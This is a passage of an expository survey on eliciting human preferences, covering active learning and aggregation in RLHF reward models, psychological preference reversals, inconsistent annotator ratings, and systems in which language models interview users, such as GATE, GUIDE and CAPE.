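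The clearest positive result comes from *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). Its method for selecting comparisons needed about 33% fewer human answers than random selection to learn an equally good preference model on Reddit summaries, and about 68% fewer on news summaries. Earlier attempts had found no benefit, which the paper attributes to poor uncertainty estimates in large language models. These results measure how well the preference model predicts people's choices, so they don't show that a language model trained on its predictions would give better answers.

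*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the language models themselves. The study trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which AI judges compare answers that the current model has just written. With the same labelling budget, active and random selection produced models whose answers the judges preferred to the original model's almost equally often, but each round of active selection took about 20 times as long.

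Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random selection, training sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities, and its average benchmark score fell by 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The stronger models benefited much less.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current model's own answers are already relevant to its training. Their selection rule may also be part of the reason. It favours prompts on which the model is uncertain, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Such pairs make poor questions by Bıyık and colleagues' standard, because the system can already predict which answer will be preferred. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against choosing questions by information gain. It also does not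 show what would happen with human judges or much larger models.

Optimal experimental design is the statistical theory of how to choose informative measurements. A D-optimal design chooses questions that minimise the volume of the region of plausible weights, much like the polyhedral methods in market research. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used optimal design to select batches of trajectory comparisons. They proved limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, and their agents performed about as well as agents that received the true reward. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the earlier robot studies.

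Designs made for ordinary measurements can choose badly when the answer is a choice. Suppose reward depends on one feature with a true weight of 1. In ordinary regression, the information from a comparison grows with the square of the difference in that feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we must also multiply by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better option:

| Difference in the feature | Chance of choosing the better option | Information by the regression formula | Information from a choice |
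|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 64 | 0.02 |

The regression formula would select the last comparison, whose answer is almost certain in advance. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also question whether D- and G-optimal designs suit preference learning. They propose two algorithms specifically for it, which needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

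Active selection can reduce the number of answers needed to predict preferences, but there is little evidence so far that it produces better language models. It is also less useful when an AI judge can label extra pairs cheaply than when every answer takes a doctor's time.

### Many people, one reward

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the conflicting preferences of the many people who made the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it does so by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison against the others.

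Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C, and 40% rank them B > C > A. Nobody makes mistakes, and people compare each pair equally often:

| Comparison | Actual result | Prediction of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Answer A wins a majority against each of the other two answers. But B has the highest Borda count, at 0.7 compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C, and it also ranks first in the fitted model. With C's score set at 0, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55.

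This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In the model, an answer with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total. Ranking by score therefore gives the same order as ranking by total wins. B has the most wins because it beats C every time.

If C weren't in the data, A would come first, so adding an answer that can't win changes which of the other two wins. Minimax regret and the Analytic Hierarchy Process can reverse rankings similarly. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, but if most of the data compared A with B, the fitted model would put A first.

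B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Whether it is depends on how much people care, and their choices don't reveal this. Both of these sets of utilities produce exactly the same comparisons:

| | Majority's utilities for A, B, C | Minority's utilities for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

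Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many people answer. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave them out. This seriously harms the students who need the money, while sparing the majority only a small inconvenience.

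The Borda count also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. If everyone in the majority pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

Most disagreement may be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility. Ouyang and colleagues offer some evidence that their contractors had similar preferences. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all five groups worked on the same project, and Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mainly the contractors and researchers.

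Another option is to ask people to rate each answer. If everyone uses the scale the same way, fitting the ratings by least squares recovers the average utility, given enough data. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much harder to give consistent scores. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

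Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model estimate a range of utilities for each answer. In one version it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's formula from 1927 without the correlation. A large σ marks an answer that people disagree about, and a developer can then examine it or train the model to avoid it.

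They tested the idea on a dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward models' training data didn't show which standard applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful text. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so in 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When the same distributional model used the average of the range, it scored the harmful response higher in 32% of the pairs, so the improvement came from scoring disputed responses cautiously.

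Caution is sensible when people disagree about harmful text, but it doesn't settle every disagreement. In the example with three answers, a cautious model would avoid A because 40% of people rank it last, even if they dislike it only slightly. A system that asked users what they prefer could give A to the majority and B to the rest.

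## When the question shapes the preference, 1971–2026

The methods described so far mostly assume that users have preferences before the first question and that these preferences stay the same however a system asks about them. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's answers can depend systematically on the type of question.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

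Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. No money changed hands. If a single utility function produced both answers, a student would put the higher price on the bet he had chosen. But 127 of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The table shows all the answers for six pairs:

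| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random mistakes could explain this. They assumed that a share p of the answers came from a true preference for the safe bet, and that students made mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the table, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no error rates can produce these results.

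Another experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. The 14 participants made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. After they named a price, a random offer decided whether they sold the bet or played it, so their best strategy was to state exactly what the bet was worth to them. Eleven of the 14 still reversed their preferences at least once.

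Lichtenstein then tried to talk the students out of their inconsistent answers. One student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet all three times. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, she sold him the long shot for 550 points, traded him the safe bet for it, and bought the safe bet back for 401. She was now 149 points ahead, owned both bets again, and could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Of the eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after this demonstration, and two refused to change anything.

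Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) reported reversals in a Las Vegas casino too, where gamblers bet their own money. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot, according to Slovic's review of this research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from flaws in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes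 or put the cash on the desk in front of the participants, and got much the same result.

In the 1990s, economists eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to give consistent answers when inconsistency repeatedly costs them money, but contractors who compare chatbot answers usually face no such losses.

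### Why the answers differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, while the relative size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

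Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), tested this explanation by adding a sum of cash to the choices. The student who priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400 could, for example, be offered 475 points instead of either bet. If he would rather have the 475 points than the long shot, he overpriced the long shot. Overpricing of long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals in their experiment, and circular preferences accounted for only 10%.

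People seem to give the prize more weight when they must answer in the same units as the prize. Slovic reports that preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. Reversals also occur without risk. Most people preferred $1,600 in a year and a half to $2,500 in five years, but most also put a higher price on the $2,500.

Choices can be distorted too. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with matching, in which the person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. One of their problems concerned two road safety programmes:

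| | Expected casualties per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X prevents more casualties than programme Y, at a cost of about $614,000 for each extra casualty prevented. When people chose between the two, 67% picked X. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. The researchers used these answers to infer what each person would choose. For example, someone who said that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million should reject X at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured X.

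The Bradley–Terry model puts X 0.7 points above Y when fitted to the direct choices, but 3.2 points below Y when fitted to the inferred choices. Asking more people would make both estimates more precise, but it wouldn't bring them closer together.

Tversky and colleagues proposed that the more prominent attribute, here safety, counts for more in choice than in matching. A person choosing can take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and to justify. Matching requires her to work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of the other.

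In the apartment interview, the tenant judged a 10-square-metre flat 20 minutes from work to be as good as a 30-square-metre flat an hour away. In a 1975 study, Slovic had people match pairs of options so that they were equally attractive, then choose between them in a later session. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, although they had declared the two equal. The tenant cares more about the walk, so she would probably choose the near flat. A system that learned from her choices would then give the walk more weight than the analyst did.

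### What this means for comparison queries

A comparison query is one elicitation procedure among several, and it has its own bias. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the prominent attribute most when they chose or judged strength of preference, less when they rated options, and least when they matched options or stated prices. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) attributes this effect to the task's goal. People give the prominent attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart, as a comparison query asks them to do, than when they are trying to make options equal.

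Suppose contractors regard accuracy as the most important quality of a chatbot's answer. They might choose a slightly more accurate answer over a much clearer one, even though they would accept that loss of accuracy when asked to state the trade-off. A reward model trained on their choices would then give accuracy more weight than their stated trade-offs imply. These experiments didn't involve chatbots, so the size of the effect with chatbots is uncertain. It is also unclear whether to trust the choices or the stated trade-offs. Slovic points out that "overpricing" only describes a gap between prices and choices, and doesn't imply that the choices are right.

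Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, especially when considering complex or unfamiliar options such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. They may start from a convenient number, rely on the most important attribute, or ignore features that the options share. Different questions encourage different strategies. In one study he describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each was worth. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. A government that relied on prices would therefore reach a different decision from one that relied on choices.

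But people may still have stable values when their preferences reverse. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that, under certain conditions, the same underlying values could account for both ratings and prices if people combined them differently. In their account, a person adds her value for the odds to her value for the prize when she rates a bet, and multiplies the two when she prices it. Suppose the safe bet scores 9 for its odds and 3 for its prize, and the long shot scores 4 and 7. The safe bet has the higher sum (12 to 11), so she rates it higher, but the long shot has the higher product (28 to 27), so she prices it higher. Her preference reverses although none of the four values has changed. A designer might recover these values by modelling each type of question separately, but would still have to decide which way of combining them should guide the decision.

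### Unstable ratings in RLHF data

Contractors who judge chatbots often have to answer questions they have never thought about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of the contractors' answers don't express any preference. They cite Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude in that it rests on real considerations, but which ones depends on what the question brings to mind.

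Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

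| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The 36% figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, people's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, though the person may not have understood that the second request was dangerous.

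In PRISM, some people had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
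| Error in doing the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 | An answer agreeing with a statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

This sample is small and contains only large disagreements, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether an item gives people any basis for a preference. Most cases fell into the category that includes greetings, and unstable opinions about greetings probably do less harm to a chatbot's values than unstable opinions about politics.

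The effect on judgements of harm is more worrying. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. For example, suppose five people rate a request 80, 70, 45, 40 and 30, and anything above 50 counts as harmful. Three of the five call it harmless, but if the last two people are removed, two of the remaining three call it harmful.

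Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness. Filtering also changes whose opinions count. The researchers did not retrain a reward model and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

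Both datasets contain ratings, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. A person who rates an answer 50 one day and 80 the next may be using the scale differently, and might prefer that answer to the same alternative on both days. Comparisons avoid this problem, but the setting can still influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own views to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

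### How much can a noise model absorb?

Many machine-learning researchers would treat unstable answers as noise. One existing method is to give each annotator a reliability β and multiply every difference in score by it in the Bradley–Terry model. If A is better by 1 point, an annotator with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. A choice by the more reliable annotator then carries about 42 times as much information about the gap. Someone with β = 0 chooses at random, so their answers don't affect the learned scores, which is the right way to handle a non-attitude. However, researchers usually have to estimate β from how well a person agrees with others, so they can mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. Repeating questions would help them tell the two apart.

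Another defence is that errors average out. If each rating has a random error of 20 points, the average of 100 independent ratings has an error of 2. A reward model can get some of the same benefit by averaging over similar answers. Averaging reduces mistakes that vary from person to person, but it doesn't remove a bias that most people share, such as the extra weight on safety in the choice between road programmes.

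Even a preference that changes with the context can be informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, we can treat this as a weak preference for A, equal to a score difference of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. But the same 75% could come from a person who always picks the answer on the left, if A was there three times out of four. Random placement would reveal that she has no preference between them. The designer can't distinguish these cases from the choice rate alone and has to know what made the answers vary.

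Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences in many RLHF tasks, particularly when one answer is clearly better. RLHF evidently works to some extent, since contractors usually preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. But that test also used comparisons, so it would not expose a bias that comparisons create.

### Checking answers and reconciling them

Decision analysts ask about the same preference in several ways and discuss any inconsistent answers with the person. Slovic cites a proposal to do this openly for environmental decisions, using a multiattribute interview to help people build their values step by step. Its designers would work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Values built this way can be easier to defend than a quick answer because the person has seen the trade-offs and can explain her reasons.

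But pressure to be consistent can produce answers people don't believe. The student who lost 149 points considered lowering his price for the long shot from 550 to 399, "Just to make myself look rational", but felt that 399 was too little. He also insisted that he would be happier playing the safe bet. An analyst who required consistency would have recorded a price the student rejected. Such interviews take too long for every prompt in a large RLHF dataset, but developers could use them on a small sample of important disagreements.

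Repeating some questions is cheaper. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability p each time, independently. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

If a rater independently picks her preferred answer with probability p each time she sees a pair, the chance that she chooses the same answer twice is 50% if she has no preference, 62.5% if p is 75%, and 82% if p is 90%. Weak preferences therefore look much like random clicking, and it takes about 64 repeated pairs before the gap between 50% and 62.5% is twice the standard error. Developers should also swap the positions of the answers when they repeat a pair, because someone who always picks the left one will appear perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and will contradict herself every time if it changes.

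Repetition can't detect every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, but the developer would be averaging answers to two different questions. Interviewing annotators about how they understand the instructions could reveal the difference.

### Teaching people to fit the model

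A designer can also try to get people to answer the way the response model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a delivery game. Participants first learned how the game awards points, then compared short stretches of driving. As with the robot and its charging dock, judging by summed reward can give a different answer from judging by regret. A van that goes out of its way for a coin may have a higher summed reward than one that drives straight towards its destination, but also more regret.

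In one experiment, some participants saw the sum of rewards for each stretch, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards whichever one they saw. This version was only a demonstration, because in a real system the rewards aren't known in advance.

In another experiment, groups of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and apply it to their choices. Both kinds of training worked. Reward functions learned from the choices of people trained on regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices, but training on summed rewards had no such benefit. When participants moved on to a different game with a spaceship, only the training on summed rewards still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game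 had tired participants. Simply rewording the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some response models and settings.

The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is a fair description of the game, because the experimenters had assigned the rewards and could check the answers against them. Such training resembles an analyst explaining what a midvalue is so that the tenant answers the question the analyst meant to ask.

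People's own wishes can't be checked against an assigned reward function. If a contractor has no settled view about whether a chatbot should comfort someone or correct them, teaching her a rule for choosing may give her the view that the developer then records. Her answers will fit the response model better, but that isn't evidence that the model describes what she wanted before she was taught the rule. The experiment with displayed numbers is another reason for caution, because the same kind of interface moved people in either direction.

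### Choosing questions when preferences change

Unstable preferences are a particular problem for systems that choose each question based on earlier answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with simulated people. Their motivating examples include deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. Most people have not considered such a choice, so their views may shift during the interview.

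Suppose a system assigns equal probability to a person caring mostly about waiting time and caring mostly about years of life gained. It asks her to choose between a patient who has waited longer and one who would live longer, and allows for a 10% error rate in her answers. The first question yields 0.53 bits of information. If she favours waiting time four times in a row, the odds that she cares mostly about it reach 6,561 to 1, and another question of this type would yield almost no information. A system that maximises information gain would therefore ask about something else, such as the patients' dependants.

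If she decides that years of life matter more, the system is unlikely to ask the question that would reveal the change. Even if it does, it needs four opposite answers to return to even odds. A system that chose its questions at random would return to the subject by chance.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who simplified their preferences after some comparisons, made them more complex, or changed them entirely. When the patients being compared differed on only a few features, a Bayesian system that chose its questions actively recovered quickly and still learned faster than one that asked random questions. When there were many features and preferences changed drastically, active selection was no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

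The source of the noise also mattered. The Bayesian system kept its advantage when people had fixed utilities and made more mistakes on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry model. When their utilities varied from one answer to the next, it kept its advantage only if the variation was small. Active selection also lost its advantage when the system's model of preferences was badly wrong, for example when the model was a weighted sum but people followed a series of if-then rules.

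A designer who expects people's views to shift could start with practice questions, repeat a few early comparisons later in the interview, and give the newer answers more weight.

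## Language models that ask the questions, 2023–2026

RLHF collects judgements from many people to train one model for everybody, but that model can also interview a single person. It can ask a tenant what matters to her in a flat, interpret whatever she types, and ask follow-up questions. The shopping interfaces of the 1990s could handle only the attributes and critiques their designers had anticipated.

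### Five minutes with GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to question a person for five minutes, either by inventing examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

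The study had 388 participants and three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a participant would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead of answering the model's questions. In the article task, others labelled real articles that a program chose either at random or to cover a wide range of topics.

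The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three tasks, although for email addresses only the invented examples did so reliably. They beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of accuracy, and in seven of ten when the speed of improvement also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs every time, but the study was too small to confirm this for the bread task. In the article task, open questions worked significantly better than labelling. One question can establish whether someone who likes articles about tennis follows the tournaments or wants to improve her serve.

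Participants generally found the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and found the yes-or-no questions and examples easier. In the email task, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may have been chance, but some people also stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

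### Who chooses the question

In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 chose the questions, guided only by a prompt. Developers can also train a model to ask better questions, as *STaR-GATE* (2024) does for clarifying questions. In both cases the language model decides what to ask without an explicit record of what is still uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives an example of this going wrong, in which GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a narrower question on the same subject, and then asked the narrower question again.

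The alternative is a hybrid in which the language model phrases the questions and interprets the answers, while a separate probability distribution represents uncertainty about the user's preferences and a formula selects the question. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early hybrid called OPEN. A language model lists the relevant features, a Bayesian program picks the most informative query, and the language model turns it into an ordinary question. In user studies, OPEN did better than existing methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian design.

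PEBOL, the system in the paper with the GPT-3.5 dialogue, estimates how much the user would like each item rather than how much she values each feature. The language model asks a yes-or-no question about one aspect of the items, then scores how well each item's description fits the answer.

### A hybrid system step by step

A more elaborate hybrid recommends investment portfolios. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe each portfolio by measured features such as fees and volatility, scaled from 0 to 1. A preference dimension combines several features. The one for risk gives these weights:

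| Feature | Weight | Steady portfolio | Volatile portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | −1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Volatility | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of equities | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of bonds | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ease of selling | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A portfolio's score on this dimension is the weighted sum of its features, divided by 3.4, the total size of the weights. The two invented portfolios in the table score 0.07 and −0.60. The investor's utility for a portfolio is a weighted sum of its scores on all the dimensions.

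The developer supplies the first dimensions, and the language model proposes others during the conversation. For example, if the investor mentions the climate, the model might propose sustainability. GUIDE accepts a new dimension only if it corresponds to features of the portfolios, adds something the existing dimensions lack, and doesn't combine opposing features. The system spends at least two turns looking for dimensions before it asks about trade-offs.

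GUIDE represents its uncertainty with 200 possible sets of weights, each with a probability. Suppose the investor writes, "I couldn't bear to see my savings halve." The language model scores how strongly this remark relates to each dimension, and in which direction. A formula turns the scores into an amount to add to the logarithm of each set's probability. If three sets start out equally likely, and the formula adds 0.8 for the most cautious, 0 for the middle one and −0.8 for the boldest, their probabilities become 61%, 27% and 12%. The formula limits the size of the adjustment, so one remark can't determine the weights.

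Choices between portfolios update the same probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model. Some statements, such as "nothing above 40% risk", can't be expressed as a weighted sum, so GUIDE stores them as rules. A hard rule excludes portfolios that break it, while a soft one only makes some sets of weights less likely.

To choose the next question, GUIDE works out how each set of weights would rank the portfolios. It then looks for the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. Suppose three rankings of portfolios A, B and C remain possible:

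- A, B, C, with probability 0.5
- A, C, B, with probability 0.25
- B, A, C, with probability 0.25

If the investor makes no mistakes, asking "A or B?" and asking "B or C?" both reduce the uncertainty by 0.81 bits, but only the first can change the recommendation. GUIDE's score isn't affected by differences in weights that leave the ranking unchanged. Unlike the expected value of information, however, it can be high for a question about which of two losing options is worse.

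The program also adjusts the scores, for example by lowering the scores of question types that have recently revealed little. The language model writes out the highest-scoring question only after these adjustments.

GUIDE stops asking questions once uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several rounds. It then tests its recommendation with a few comparisons chosen as the most likely to change it. If the recommendation changes, the interview continues.

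### Results with simulated investors

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, with 50 runs for each. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the investors and answered according to a hidden utility function. The table shows the average regret, measured against the best of 75 portfolios:

| System | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
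| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, plus priors from a survey of investors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, plus new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, with all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the good start to both the survey and the search for new dimensions. But adding the survey alone changed almost nothing, so finding the right dimensions seems to have mattered more. The extra question types helped slightly at first but hurt later. They suspect that late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good, and they expect that in normal use the stopping rule will end the interview before this happens.

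The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL isn't quite fair, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The hidden utilities were also weighted sums of features, which is the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE's advantage was smaller over language models that conducted the whole interview themselves, including Claude Opus 4.7. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

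### Learning which preferences go together

A hybrid can need very few questions if it has learned which preferences tend to occur together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to how an AI assistant should explain an answer. Its system, CAPE, considers 15 criteria for each task, such as humour or formal definitions, although a typical user cares about only two to four. CAPE learns how the criteria are connected from other users' complete profiles. It then asks a new user five questions, chosen by information gain, and predicts the rest of her profile. In one example, it next asks about humour if the user wants a conversational tone, and about formal definitions if she dislikes that tone.

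The users were again simulated. In this table, 0% is the quality of a generic answer and 100% is that of an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
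| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE's model of preferences has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language models it beat. The prompted model had no data on earlier users, so its low scores partly reflect missing information. The model trained by reinforcement learning had this data, but in three of the four subjects it did worse than giving everyone what the average user wants. In mathematics it asked every user the same questions.

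Asking five questions raised CAPE's result only 4 to 6 points above the result from using average preferences. Choosing the questions carefully saved about one question compared with choosing them at random. Most of the benefit came from the learned connections between criteria, which let each answer inform predictions about other criteria.

### Language models as a substitute for a survey

A new service has no earlier users to learn from, so *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a new user's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 40 minutes faster but costs 15 francs more is better by 5 francs. The estimate gives the ratio between the weights on time and money, but not their overall size, which determines how consistently the traveller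 chooses the better option. *Agentic-Priors* sets that size by assuming that a price increase of one standard deviation lowers utility by 1. If a standard deviation is 50 francs, the 5-franc advantage is worth 0.1 units of utility, and the traveller is predicted to pick the faster train 52% of the time. The system then updates the weights as it observes the traveller's choices.

They tested the method on seven datasets of choices by real people. For each one, they predicted the choices of 100 people before seeing any of that person's choices. The last column shows a model fitted to hundreds of other people's choices, with the same personal details:

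| Choices about | No information | Language model, task only | Language model, with personal details | Population data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss trains and cars | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Journeys in London | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| Cars in the US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
| Cars in China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Electric cars | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
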